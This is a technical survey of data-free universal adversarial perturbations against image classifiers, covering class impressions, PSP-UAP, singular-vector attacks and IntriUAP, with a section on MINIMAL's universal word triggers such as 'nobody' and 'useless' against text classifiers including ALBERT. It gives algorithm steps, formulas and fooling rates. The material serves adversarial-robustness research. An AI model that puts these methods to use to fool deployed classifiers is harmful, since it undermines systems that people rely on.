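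TRM-UAP changed an average of 86.39% of labels across AlexNet, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152 and GoogLeNet, compared with 84.1% for Cosine-UAP fitted to jigsaw images. Its advantage over GD-UAP is harder to judge because GD-UAP's results vary with the setup. Mopuri and colleagues reported that GD-UAP with the range prior changed 63.08% of labels on VGG16 and 71.44% on GoogLeNet. When Liu and colleagues ran GD-UAP in their own setup, it changed 90.01% on VGG16 and 45.87% on GoogLeNet. These shifts of more than 25 points are larger than most of the differences between methods. TRM-UAP's 94.30% on VGG16 is 31 points above Mopuri and colleagues' figure for GD-UAP, but only about four above Liu and colleagues' figure.

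### A large activation is not a changed label

A perturbation that doubles every activation in the last convolutional layer also doubles the logits if the network computes them as weighted sums of those activations, with no constants added. Logits of (5, 1, 0) for dog, teapot and bridge become (10, 2, 0), so the label is still "dog" even though the loss has improved. Activation losses work in practice because large disturbances usually change the balance between the classes too, but the formula doesn't require this.

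Even where a larger disturbance changes more labels, the two do not rise in proportion. On VGG-16, Mopuri and colleagues measured how far each perturbation shifted the input to the final classification layer, relative to that input's size. The shift was 0.87 without a prior (fooling rate 45.47%), 1.14 with the range prior (63.08%) and 3.17 with real images (77.77%). Using real images instead of the range prior nearly tripled the shift but raised the fooling rate by only about 15 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that GD-UAP's perturbation dominates the network's last few layers less than Cosine-UAP's does, possibly because GD-UAP's loss spreads the optimization across all the layers.

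This weakness matters little when an attacker has only noise to fit on. Over the five networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the published GD-UAP results with the range prior average 64.7%, and Cosine-UAP averaged 67.9% on Gaussian noise. The weakness matters much more when the attacker has photographs. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of methods that use a few dozen images, GD-UAP with 49 images reached 72.80% on VGG16 and 56.40% on ResNet50, while Cosine-UAP with 32 reached 93.5% and 91.8%. Cosine-UAP also rotated, cropped and flipped its images, and the GD-UAP results may come from different copies of the networks, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the loss. Still, an attacker with even 32 target photographs would do better to use a loss based on the network's output.

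The problem is clearer with newer architectures. Lee and colleagues fitted TRM-UAP to DeiT3, a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The resulting perturbation changed an average of 36.01% of labels on five older convolutional networks but only 6.73% on DeiT3 itself, so the fitting hardly affected DeiT3's decisions, whatever it did to the network's internal values. Lee and colleagues' own method, PSP-UAP, which reuses the activation loss, changed only 9.54% of labels on DeiT3. They note that both methods were designed for convolutional networks.

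### What noise leaves out

Noise can match the brightness and contrast of photographs, but it contains no outlines, surfaces or objects for the perturbation to overcome. This is probably why Cosine-UAP did better with jigsaw images than with noise, and better still with photographs.

Augmenting the noise cannot make up for this. Lee and colleagues weakened both GD-UAP and TRM-UAP when they applied rotation, scaling and block shuffling to the noise. Rotating noise only produces more noise, unlike rotating a photograph of a dog, which gives the network a new view of a familiar object. The same transformations helped once the optimisation images included pieces of the unfinished perturbation, which by then contained patterns that the network recognises.

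Later data-free methods achieved higher fooling rates. On the same five networks, the data-free version of AT-UAP (2022) averaged 87.95% and PSP-UAP (2025) averaged 89.95%. The largest recent gain was on ResNet152, where activation losses had been least effective. PSP-UAP reached 85.65% on that network, up from 67.46% for TRM-UAP. AT-UAP fitted to real ImageNet photographs averages about 95%, so on these older convolutional networks the best data-free average is now about five points lower.

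## Making synthetic images from the model and from the perturbation

A network that recognises squirrel monkeys must hold some information in its weights about what they look like. An attacker can use that information to make optimisation images, starting from noise and changing it until the network classifies it as a squirrel monkey. A more recent method cuts its images from the unfinished perturbation, which also contains patterns the network recognises.

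### Class impressions

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, called images made from a network's weights "class impressions". The impression of class c is

CI_c = argmaxₓ l_c(x),

where l_c is the logit of that class. The program fills an image with random values between 0 and 255, computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every pixel, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises it. It works like an attack on a single image, but with no budget.

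The program raises the class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the other logits fall. If the noise has a logit of 1 for each of dog, teapot and bridge, the probability of "dog" is 33%. Lowering the other two logits to −3 raises it to 96%, although the image contains no more evidence of a dog than before.

During the fitting, the program also rotates the image by up to five degrees, rescales and crops it, shifts its colours and adds a little noise, so the pattern has to survive small changes, as the content of a photograph does. The program stops when the class's probability reaches a target drawn at random between 55% and 99%, so the collection includes both easy and difficult images. Mopuri and colleagues made ten impressions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, starting from different noise each time. The impressions don't look like photographs,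 but they contain natural-looking patterns related to the class, scattered over the image at different angles.

### Training a generator on the impressions

The impressions come with labels, so the attacker can use a loss based on the network's output. Mopuri and colleagues did not fit a single δ. They trained a small network G, which turns a list z of ten random numbers into a perturbation within the budget of 10. Its main loss is

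−log(1 − p_c(x + G(z))),

where p_c is the probability of the label that the target network gives the clean impression x. The gradient of this loss with respect to that label's logit is p_c itself. An impression that still keeps its label therefore has the most influence, and one that has lost it has almost none. Cross-entropy does the opposite.

With this loss alone, G could learn to produce the same strong perturbation for every z. A second term prevents this by rewarding differences between the outputs when two different perturbations are added to the same impression. Once trained, G produces a new perturbation in a single pass, which makes it harder to defend against. When Mopuri and colleagues retrained a target network on perturbed images for two epochs, the generator's fooling rate fell from 75.28% to 62.51%, but a new generator trained against the retrained network reached 68.72%.

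The table compares class impressions with noise and with real images. The GD-UAP column repeats the results with the range prior, and the last column gives the original procedure's results with 10,000 ImageNet images.

| Network | GD-UAP, noise | Class impressions | Original procedure, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 91.81% | 92.37% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 87.02% | 89.04% | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 71.44% | 75.28% | 78.9% |
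| VGG-16 | 63.08% | 71.59% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 64.67% | 72.84% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 37.30% | 60.72% | 84.0% |
| Average | 69.2% | 77.0% | 84.3% |

(A summary elsewhere in the paper gives averages of 76.41% and 84.67%. It lists 69.45% for class impressions on VGG-19, which the full results give as that perturbation's rate on VGG-16.)

Class impressions beat noise by less than a point on VGG-F but by 23 points on ResNet-152. This suggests that deeper networks need optimisation images with recognisable content, though the two methods also use different losses. The loss can matter more than the images, since Cosine-UAP later beat class impressions on both VGG-16 and ResNet-152 using only jigsaw images.

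### The risk of overfitting to the surrogate

An impression only has to be classified as intended by the network used to make it. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models as Substitute for the Unavailable Training Data*, by Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021), compares these images to adversarial examples with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The network classifies them like its training images, though they don't look like those images to a person. A perturbation fitted to them may exploit the quirks of that network and then fail on another that uses different features to recognize a dog. Lee and colleagues say such perturbations often transfer poorly because of this kind of overfitting.

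In the 2018 results, fooling rates dropped sharply when perturbations were tested on other networks, but the results don't show that synthetic images caused the drop. Mopuri and colleagues tested each perturbation on the five networks not used to make it. Across all 30 pairs, the fooling rate averaged 56.1%, 21 points below the average on the surrogate networks. The original procedure, fitted to real photographs, fell by 32 points to 52.3%. On these figures, class impressions transferred slightly better than photographs, though a stronger method using real images would be a harder test.

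An attacker can reduce the risk by using several surrogates. Mopuri and colleagues made impressions that raised the average logit of a class across CaffeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and trained one generator against all three. Its perturbations changed 68.52% of labels on the three remaining networks, compared with 61.46% for the best generator trained on a single surrogate. Both the impressions and the generator's loss used all three networks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from more general images and how much from attacking more models.

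### More varied impressions

Impressions of the same class tend to look alike because each is optimized to make that class's logit as high as possible. A photograph of a cat usually produces a more mixed output, perhaps 80% "cat" and 15% "dog". Nayak and colleagues therefore sample a full set of class probabilities as the target and change the noise until the network's output matches it.

The lists of target probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Nayak and colleagues shape the distribution using similarities between classes, which they calculate from the network's weights, so a target for "cat" tends to give more of the remaining probability to "dog" than to "lorry". Another setting controls how concentrated the probabilities are. At one extreme, almost all the probability goes to a single class, so class impressions are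 a special case of these "data impressions".

Nayak and colleagues compared the two kinds of image on small ten-class problems, using the fooling and diversity losses from the 2018 paper for both.

| Network and data | Class impressions | Data impressions |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.18% | 94.23% |
| LeNet, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 91.29% | 96.37% |
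| LeNet, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91.10% | 96.45% |

The gain of four to five points is consistent and removes about half of the remaining failures. But each perturbation was tested on the network its images came from, so the comparison doesn't show whether the perturbations overfit to the surrogate.

More realistic images might help with that. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier methods produce images that stray from the training distribution because they use no prior knowledge of natural images. Its method extracts information from the trained network and uses it to guide a text-to-image diffusion model, which produces images closer to that distribution. An attacker could fit a universal perturbation to these images, but the attack would be data-free only in a loose sense, since the diffusion model was trained on real images.

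### Inverting a text classifier

*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) applies the same two steps to language. It first makes typical inputs for each class from the classifier's weights, then searches for a few words that work as a trigger when placed before those inputs.

A program can brighten a pixel slightly, but it can't change "the" slightly towards "enthralling". Text classifiers do, however, convert each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the program can compute a gradient for those numbers. To make an impression, it starts with a sequence such as "the the the the" and looks for the replacement word whose embedding e′ minimises

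(e′ − e)ᵀ ∇ₑL,

where e is the current word's embedding and L is the loss for the desired class. This estimates how much the swap would change the loss. With invented embeddings of two numbers each, suppose "the" is at (0, 0) and the gradient of the loss for "positive review" is (−2, 1).

| Candidate word | Embedding | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| enthrall | (1, −0.5) | −2.5 |
| table | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.3 |
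| dull | (−1, 0.5) | +2.5 |

The program would favour "enthrall". The estimate is approximate when the program replaces one word with another, so it keeps several promising sequences, measures their actual loss, and repeats the search from the best ones. For a sentiment classifier, the finished impressions were strings of words such as "captivating", "enthrall" and "artistry" for positive reviews and "spiritless", "ill-conceived" and "laziest" for negative ones.

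The trigger search uses the same formula. The program places a trigger before each impression of one class, averages the gradient over the batch, and swaps words to make the classifier choose a different class. Singla and colleagues used 300 or 400 impressions per task. They compared their method with an earlier one by Wallace and colleagues, which needs real examples and used 900 for sentiment and 9,000 for inference.

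The triggers were tested on three tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. In natural language inference, it decides whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table gives accuracy on real test examples, with three-word triggers for sentiment and paraphrase and the best single-word triggers for inference.

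| Task and model | True class | No trigger | Trigger from real examples | Trigger from impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | Positive | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | Negative | 80.3% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Inference, ESIM | Entailment | 91% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Inference, ESIM | Neutral | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Inference, ESIM | Contradiction | 79% | 64% | 66% |
| Paraphrase, ALBERT | Paraphrase | 95% | – | 45% |
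| Paraphrase, ALBERT | Not a paraphrase | 80.9% | – | 61.6% |

Impressions worked almost as well as real examples on the two tasks where Singla and colleagues compared them. The two searches often found nearly the same trigger. Against positive reviews, real examples gave "worthless endurance useless" and impressions gave "useless endurance useless". Against entailment, both gave the single word "nobody". For the paraphrase task, the paper reports drops of more than 70% for both classes, but the accuracies it lists fell by only 50 and 19 points.

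Some of these triggers also change what the text means. Singla and colleagues removed words with an obvious sentiment from the search, but "useless" evidently remained. A person might also think less of a film whose review begins with that word. Similarly, "nobody" at the start of a sentence can reverse its meaning. A change in meaning explains the effect of other triggers less well. For example, the word "cats" doesn't negate anything, yet it cut accuracy on entailment to 0.69%.

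### Why typical words make good triggers

Singla and colleagues found that the words in the impressions indicate the class much more strongly than randomly chosen words do. Many of them reflect accidents in how people wrote the dataset. In the inference data, for example, "sleeping" and "asleep" are especially common in second sentences that contradict the first. Earlier research had found that a model can reach 67% accuracy on this task from the second sentence alone.

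If the classifier relies on such words, an attacker hardly needs the trigger search. Singla and colleagues took single words from the impressions of one class and placed them before real examples of another. The word "nap", from an impression of contradiction, lowered ESIM's accuracy on entailment from 91% to 2%. Words from entailment impressions had little effect on contradictions, where accuracy fell from 79% to about 70%. (The paper's discussion describes these two cases the other way round, but 91% is the model's accuracy on entailment.)

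This also helps explain why triggers can work on other models. Two classifiers trained on the same sentences can learn the same shortcut even if their designs differ. "Nobody" cut a second inference model's accuracy on entailment to 0.18%, and the sentiment triggers lowered the accuracy of a model with different embeddings from about 86% to between 32% and 35%. But not every trigger transfers. "Orangutan" lowered ESIM's accuracy on neutral pairs to 12%, but lowered the second model's only from 80% to 75%.

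### PSP-UAP: using the perturbation as a source of images

To make 10,000 class impressions, an attacker must run 10,000 separate optimisations before starting on the perturbation. Lee and colleagues avoid that stage with PSP-UAP, named for its "pseudo-semantic prior". They noticed that different parts of a universal perturbation resemble different classes. Partway through one fitting on DenseNet121, the network classified the whole perturbation as "safe" and enlarged crops of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". The perturbation can therefore supply a changing set of images with some recognisable content.

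One iteration works as follows:

1. Draw random noise z and add the current perturbation, which gives z + δ.
2. Cut ten random regions out of this image and enlarge each to full size. These are the optimisation images, x₁ to x₁₀.
3. Make a second copy of each image with δ added to it.
4. Choose a rotation of up to six degrees, a change of scale by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or a shuffle of the image's four quarters. Apply the same transformation T to both copies.
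5. Run both copies through the surrogate and compare its outputs, to find out how strongly δ affects each image.
6. Compute the activation loss on the copies with δ, giving more weight to the images that δ affects least.
7. Move δ in the direction that raises the activations, and clip it to the budget.

The program then applies GD-UAP's saturation check and repeats the process with new noise and the updated δ, for up to 10,000 iterations. Each image has an enlarged fragment of δ in the background and the full-size δ on top. The fragment stands in for the photograph that the full-size δ has to overcome.

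### Weighting the difficult crops

Step 5 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P is the surrogate's output for the transformed crop and Q its output after adding δ, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ),

where i runs over the classes. It is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight of image n is wₙ = 1 / D(Pₙ‖Qₙ). Lee and colleagues first soften the probabilities so that a single class does not take almost all of the total.

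The following invented outputs, with three classes and natural logarithms, show the effect.

| Crop | Output without δ (coral, puck, safe) | Output with δ | Divergence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles coral | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| Resembles a puck | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) | 0.023 | 44 |

The perturbation already makes the model classify the coral crop as a safe, but the model still classifies the puck crop as a puck. The puck crop gets about 51 times as much weight as the coral crop, so the next update concentrates on it.

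With hᵢ for the activations of layer i, as in GD-UAP, the method maximises

Σₙ wₙ Σᵢ log ‖hᵢ(T(xₙ + δ))‖₂.

The published formula puts the weight inside the logarithm, where it could not have this effect. Since log(w‖h‖) equals log w + log ‖h‖, a weight treated as a constant would disappear from the gradient. If the gradient also ran through the weight, the optimiser would tend to increase w by making δ change the output less. The formula above matches the paper's description of the weights, and the program presumably does something similar.

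### Results on the surrogate and on other networks

PSP-UAP's average fooling rate on its own surrogates is 89.95%, compared with 86.39% for TRM-UAP and 87.95% for the data-free AT-UAP. This lead comes entirely from ResNet152. On the other four networks, PSP-UAP averages 91.0%, TRM-UAP 91.1% and AT-UAP 91.7%.

The advantage is broader when a perturbation has to work on several networks. Each figure in the next table averages results over the same five target networks, including the surrogate. SGA had access to real ImageNet images.

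| Surrogate | TRM-UAP, no images | PSP-UAP, no images | SGA, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 54.14% | 71.52% | 62.05% |
| VGG16 | 69.38% | 75.65% | 69.27% |
| VGG19 | 64.17% | 72.81% | 70.37% |
| ResNet152 | 65.81% | 79.28% | 74.09% |
| GoogLeNet | 72.78% | 72.39% | 75.90% |

PSP-UAP beat SGA with four of the five surrogates, although SGA was always stronger on the surrogate itself. With ResNet152 as the surrogate, SGA changed 94.04% of that network's labels and PSP-UAP changed 85.65%. On the other four networks, PSP-UAP averaged 77.7% and SGA averaged 69.1%. The PSP-UAP perturbation changed more labels on VGG16 (88.59%) and VGG19 (87.35%) than on ResNet152.

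Real images can thus help a perturbation fit its surrogate closely without helping it as much elsewhere. The size of PSP-UAP's lead over SGA is less certain. Lee and colleagues may have copied the figures for SGA on its own surrogates, since these match the originally published ones and they report no variation between runs for them. If so, the two methods could have attacked different copies of the networks, which has shifted other published results considerably.

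The comparison with TRM-UAP is more reliable because Lee and colleagues ran both methods five times. They also repeated the comparison on four other convolutional networks, and PSP-UAP had the higher average with every surrogate, leading by 17.0 points with DenseNet121 and 2.7 with Inception-v3. They found that PSP-UAP still led with perturbation budgets of 8 and 16, and after JPEG compression, which removes some of an image's fine detail. With compression, the perturbations PSP-UAP made on ResNet152 changed 58.61% of that network's labels, compared with 39.94% for TRM-UAP's.

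### Transformations need something to transform

Rotating, scaling and shuffling images often helps single-image attacks transfer to other networks, but it weakens GD-UAP and TRM-UAP when the images are plain noise. Lee and colleagues tested this with perturbations made on ResNet152, using ten images per update and averaging the fooling rates over five networks. Replacing the noise with crops from the perturbation raised the average for both methods, and adding the transformations and the weights gave both their highest averages.

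The harm probably comes from transforming the perturbation itself. PSP-UAP transforms the crop and δ together, so δ is partly optimised to work when rotated or cut into quarters, even though the attacker will always add it to photographs untransformed. Crops that contain recognisable patterns can make up for this, because transforming them gives the perturbation new versions of those patterns to overcome, but plain noise has no such benefit.

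Lee and colleagues report that transformations still occasionally lower the fooling rate on the surrogate, even when the images have content. They attribute this to the activation loss, which includes early layers, because rotation and scaling disturb these layers more than later ones. A loss based only on the network's output might be affected less.

How much each part of PSP-UAP helps depends on the network. The crops, the transformations and the weights each improved the attack on ResNet152, but the crops made less difference on AlexNet. With VGG19 and Inception-v3 as surrogates, adding the weights without the transformations reduced the fooling rate on several target networks. The number of crops matters little, and a single crop per iteration was enough to beat the earlier data-free methods on the validation set.

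These experiments show that the crops work better than noise, but not that they do so because they resemble objects. Enlarged crops also have smoother areas and larger shapes than noise, and jigsaw images benefit considerably from such structure without depicting anything. Applying the same transformations to jigsaws would help separate the two explanations. Lee and colleagues also observed that the perturbation's patterns are less diverse later in the fitting, so the crops become less varied over time.

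## Computing a perturbation from the network's weights

Methods such as class impressions use a network's weights to make images, then fit a perturbation to those images. The weights also directly determine which changes to an input a layer enlarges and which it shrinks. An attacker can find the changes the layer enlarges most and build a perturbation from them, using a few photographs or none.

### Singular vectors

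Apart from its activation function, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants, which cancel when one output is subtracted from another. For example, a matrix with 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere stretches an input change of (1, 0) to (3, 0) and shrinks (0, 1) to (0, 0.5). Other changes of length 1 come out with lengths between 0.5 and 3. The diagonal change (0.71, 0.71) comes out with length 2.15.

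The two axes are this matrix's singular vectors, and 3 and 0.5 are its singular values. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular directions like these, though they rarely lie along the axes. For a network's first layer, the top singular vector is a pattern the size of the input image.

"Length" here means the square root of the sum of squares, but the usual budget limits each pixel separately. If each of the two numbers may change by up to 1, the best choice is (1, 1), which becomes (3, 0.5) and has length 3.04. Under a per-pixel budget, some pattern that uses the full budget at every pixel always does at least as well as the top singular vector.

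The matrix of a real layer is usually too large to store, but an attacker can find its top singular vector with the power method, which starts from a random v and repeats

v ← MᵀMv / ‖MᵀMv‖₂.

In the example, each round multiplies the first number by 9 and the second by 0.25 before rescaling, so v soon points along the first axis. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, compute MᵀMv as the gradient of half the squared length of the layer's response to v, which avoids writing out M for convolutional layers.

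### The Jacobian at a few dozen photographs

Khrulkov and Oseledets, in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, apply the idea to everything between the picture and a chosen hidden layer. That part of the network isn't linear, but for a small perturbation it behaves almost as if it were:

h(x + δ) − h(x) ≈ J(x)δ.

Here h(x) lists the layer's outputs, and J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of its local responses: how much each output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The method looks for one δ that disturbs the layer strongly for all the photographs:

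maximise Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)δ‖_q^q, subject to ‖δ‖∞ = 10.

A large q favours disturbing a few units very strongly, and a small q favours disturbing many. For the per-pixel budget, the power method becomes

δ ← 10 · sign( Σⱼ J(xⱼ)ᵀ ψ_q(J(xⱼ)δ) ),

where ψ_q raises the size of each entry to the power q − 1 and keeps its sign. Like SPGD, the method keeps only the sign of what comes back to the pixels. Unlike SPGD, it replaces δ completely each time, so every pixel is always at the limit.

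With 64 images and q = 10, the best perturbations changed the predicted label for 52% of ImageNet validation images on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet50. With q = 5, the fooling rate on VGG-19 settled at roughly 63%. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that 32 images and 30 rounds take about a minute and give a fooling rate near 60%. In their tests, the original universal-perturbation procedure took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached roughly 20%.

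Enlarging a disturbance inside the network evidently helps to change labels, but a layer's singular value is a poor guide to how many labels its perturbation will change. On VGG-19, the output of the second pooling layer had a singular value of 785, and its perturbation changed 60% of labels. The next convolutional layer had a singular value of 1,275, but its perturbation changed only 33%. The pooling layer's perturbation also changed 60% of labels on VGG-16, more than the best one made for VGG-16 itself.

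Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, reran the method on newer networks with 256 images. It changed 50.05% of labels on ResNet101, 35.93% on ResNet152, 31.1% on the transformer DeiT and only 13.49% on EfficientNet-B3. The gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues did worse on every network, with 15.05% on ResNet152. But Kuvshinova and colleagues chose the layer and q by testing on 5,000 other ImageNet images, so these rates required much more target data than the fitting did. Their preferred q also differed from the earlier paper's, as low values usually worked better. An attacker with only a few dozen images would have to choose both settings with little to go on. (Their own sparse attack reached 94.84% on ResNet152, but it changes 5% of the pixels by up to the full brightness range, so the figure isn't comparable.)

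### What is left without photographs

In a plain chain of layers with ReLU, the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices, with a set of switches after each one. A switch is 1 where ReLU passes a value and 0 where it blocks it. The input image affects the Jacobian only through these switches. Without them, the Jacobian would be the same for every image, and an attacker could compute its singular vectors from the weights alone.

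Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, showed that each of those singular vectors can be written as a single regular wave, which looks like evenly spaced stripes and has its own strength in each colour channel. This holds if the convolutional layers have no activation functions, move their filters one pixel at a time and treat the picture's opposite edges as joined.

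Real networks don't meet those assumptions, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested whether waves still fool them. They added one fixed wave, with a budget of 10, to ImageNet pictures and ran four networks on them. The wave changed between 34.6% of labels (GoogLeNet) and 49.7% (VGG16), compared with 8.2% to 11.5% for random noise. Keeping only the sign of the wave, so that every pixel used the full budget, raised the rates to between 39.5% and 53.3%. The attacker needs only a good frequency, not the network's weights, but Tsuzuku and Sato chose theirs by testing many waves on ImageNet pictures.

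The most effective waves had middle frequencies, which qualifies the finding of Zhang and colleagues, whose filtering experiments suggested that fine detail was responsible. On the smaller datasets, networks with only fully connected layers mostly lacked sensitive frequencies, as expected if the weakness comes from convolution.

### IntriUAP

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, work from the weights and treat each linear layer separately. Their method, IntriUAP, applies to what they call a "linear and 1-Lipschitz operator system". A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. ReLU has a constant of 1, since replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. Because the nonlinear operations in such a system have a constant of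 at most 1, only the linear layers can enlarge a perturbation.

Two theorems support the method. The first bounds the constant of the whole network f by the product of its layers' top singular values:

Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_ℓ‖.

The second is the standard matrix fact that, among all inputs of length 1, a layer's top singular vector vₖ produces the longest output, whose length is the top singular value ‖Wₖ‖.

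Write dₖ for the disturbance that reaches layer k, so d₁ is δ itself. IntriUAP solves

maximise Σₖ |⟨dₖ(δ), vₖ⟩|, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10,

where ⟨dₖ, vₖ⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The absolute value is there because vₖ and −vₖ are enlarged equally. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute vₖ for every linear layer, including convolutional layers and batch normalisation, which is a fixed rescaling once training is over.
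2. Draw noise to use as the input x, and choose a starting δ.
3. For each layer, compute dₖ₊₁ = Wₖ(xₖ + dₖ) − Wₖxₖ.
4. Add up the products with the singular vectors and compute the gradient with respect to δ.
5. Update δ with Adam and clip it to the budget.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss settles.

As written, step 3 makes the noise irrelevant, because Wₖxₖ cancels and leaves Wₖdₖ. Yet the type of noise changes the results considerably. The program may also pass both signals through ReLU, in which case the noise would determine which units are active. Or the noise may determine the starting δ, since the paper describes its role in both ways.

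The sum depends on the size of the disturbances as well as their direction. Disturbances usually grow from layer to layer, so later layers can outweigh earlier ones. GD-UAP avoids this by adding logarithms instead.

### White-box results

The table gives fooling rates on the ImageNet validation set when the attacker has the whole network.

| Network | Noise with the range of real images | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
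|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.03% | 92.61% | 92.58% |
| VGG16 | 93.40% | 86.03% | 80.40% |
| VGG19 | 92.28% | 82.00% | 81.56% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.42% | 47.80% | 45.56% |
| ResNet152 | 65.47% | 50.50% | 48.00% |

(Another table in the paper gives 91.60% for AlexNet in the first column.)

On AlexNet and the two VGG networks, these rates are among the best for methods that use no images. Over all five networks, the best column averages 81.1%, below Cosine-UAP on jigsaw images (84.1%), TRM-UAP (86.39%) and the later PSP-UAP (89.95%). Yan and Tian call their results state of the art among data-free methods, but they do not compare them with TRM-UAP.

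The size of IntriUAP's lead over GD-UAP is also uncertain, because GD-UAP's results vary so much with the setup. On VGG16, IntriUAP's rate is 30 points above GD-UAP's published rate but only about three above the rate in Liu and colleagues' rerun. On GoogLeNet, it is below the published rate but above the rerun's. To test the singular vectors fairly, Yan and Tian could have kept IntriUAP's program and replaced each vₖ with a random direction, or simply maximised the size of dₖ, but they report neither test.

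Their comparison with methods that use a few images also contains errors. They state that the Jacobian method uses 49 images, but it uses 64, and they list its rates for VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50 under AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG16.

### How far the theorems support the method

The first theorem gives an upper bound, and a high bound doesn't mean that any perturbation comes close to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already derived this kind of bound in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found bounds between 2.75 and 11 for AlexNet's eight layers, which multiply to about 793,000. They warned that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", although a small bound does rule them out.

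The product is too high when successive layers enlarge different directions. Suppose the first layer has 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal and the second has 0.1 and 4. The top singular values multiply to 12, but the two layers together have 0.3 and 2 on the diagonal, so no disturbance grows by more than a factor of 2. The first layer's favourite direction, (1, 0), ends up at length 0.3. For changes of length 1, IntriUAP's objective would choose (0.89, 0.45), a compromise that reaches only 0.93. (A limit on each number separately would remove the conflict here, because (1, 1) suits both layers. Real layers mix thousands of values, so such an easy solution is unlikely.)

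Scaman and Virmaux show that a network reaches the bound only if each activation layer maps one layer's top output direction to the next layer's top input direction, and they expect these directions to misalign in practice. For a small ten-layer network with two inputs, the bound was 19,248, while a grid search found a true Lipschitz constant of about 17. If the directions were random and each layer had one dominant singular value, every activation layer would cut the bound by a factor of about π. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the singular vectors of real layers aren't independent, so that factor is only a rough guide.

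IntriUAP can still work with a loose bound because it tracks the disturbance through the layers and seeks a compromise between them. The theorems give a reason to target each layer's top direction, but they don't show that the sum over layers leads to the largest change in the output, let alone to a changed label.

ResNet is a harder case. Its residual blocks add their input back to their output:

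F(x) = σ(BN₂(W₂ σ(BN₁(W₁x)))) + x,

where σ is ReLU and BN is batch normalisation. Yan and Tian state that ResNet still belongs to their class, but this block isn't a plain chain of linear and 1-Lipschitz steps. If W₁ and W₂ were all zeros, the product of their norms would be 0, yet the block would pass x on unchanged, with a constant of 1. A valid bound adds 1 for the direct path. Copying and adding x could count as extra linear layers, but the matrices would then differ from the ones whose singular vectors IntriUAP uses.

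The direct path also affects which disturbances remain large. If the weighted path turns a disturbance d into −0.9d, adding d back leaves 0.1d, however much the individual layers enlarged it. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that when a direct path is added around a purely linear convolutional stack, the singular vectors are still single waves, though the wave that grows most can change.

GoogLeNet also branches, sending the same input through several parallel paths and joining their outputs, so one disturbance has to match several layers' singular vectors at once. IntriUAP did worst on the two branching networks. Depth alone can't easily explain this, because GoogLeNet has only three more layers with weights than VGG19. But Cosine-UAP, when fitted to Gaussian noise, also did much worse on GoogLeNet than on VGG19, so GoogLeNet may be harder to attack without realistic images.

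Transformers fall outside the stated class. Their self-attention layers compute weighted combinations of image patches, with weights that depend on the patches. When patches differ greatly, a small change can shift the weight from one patch to another and change the output by a large amount. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), which Yan and Tian cite for the constants of ReLU and max-pooling, proves that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant under any of the usual measures of length. Yan and Tian tested no transformers. The Jacobian method still applies to transformers because it needs only the layer's response near particular photographs, but Kuvshinova and colleagues got just 26.01% with it on the transformer ViT.

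### Knowing only the first part of the network

IntriUAP's objective doesn't use the logits, so an attacker can stop the sum at any layer. This could matter when a company builds a private classifier on the early layers of a published network. Yan and Tian tested such partial access by fitting δ to the first part of each network and using it to attack the whole network.

| Part of the network known | AlexNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | GoogLeNet |
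|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 81.35% | 57.95% | 73.51% | 40.65% |
| First 50% | 90.01% | 67.10% | 78.62% | 56.20% |
| First 75% | 92.77% | 91.49% | 91.31% | 59.81% |
| All of it | 94.03% | 93.40% | 92.28% | 60.43% |

According to the abstract, access to half the linear layers lowers the success rate by only 4%. That fits the results for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but the success rate fell by 13.7 points on VGG19 and 26.3 points on VGG16. The table has no results for ResNet152.

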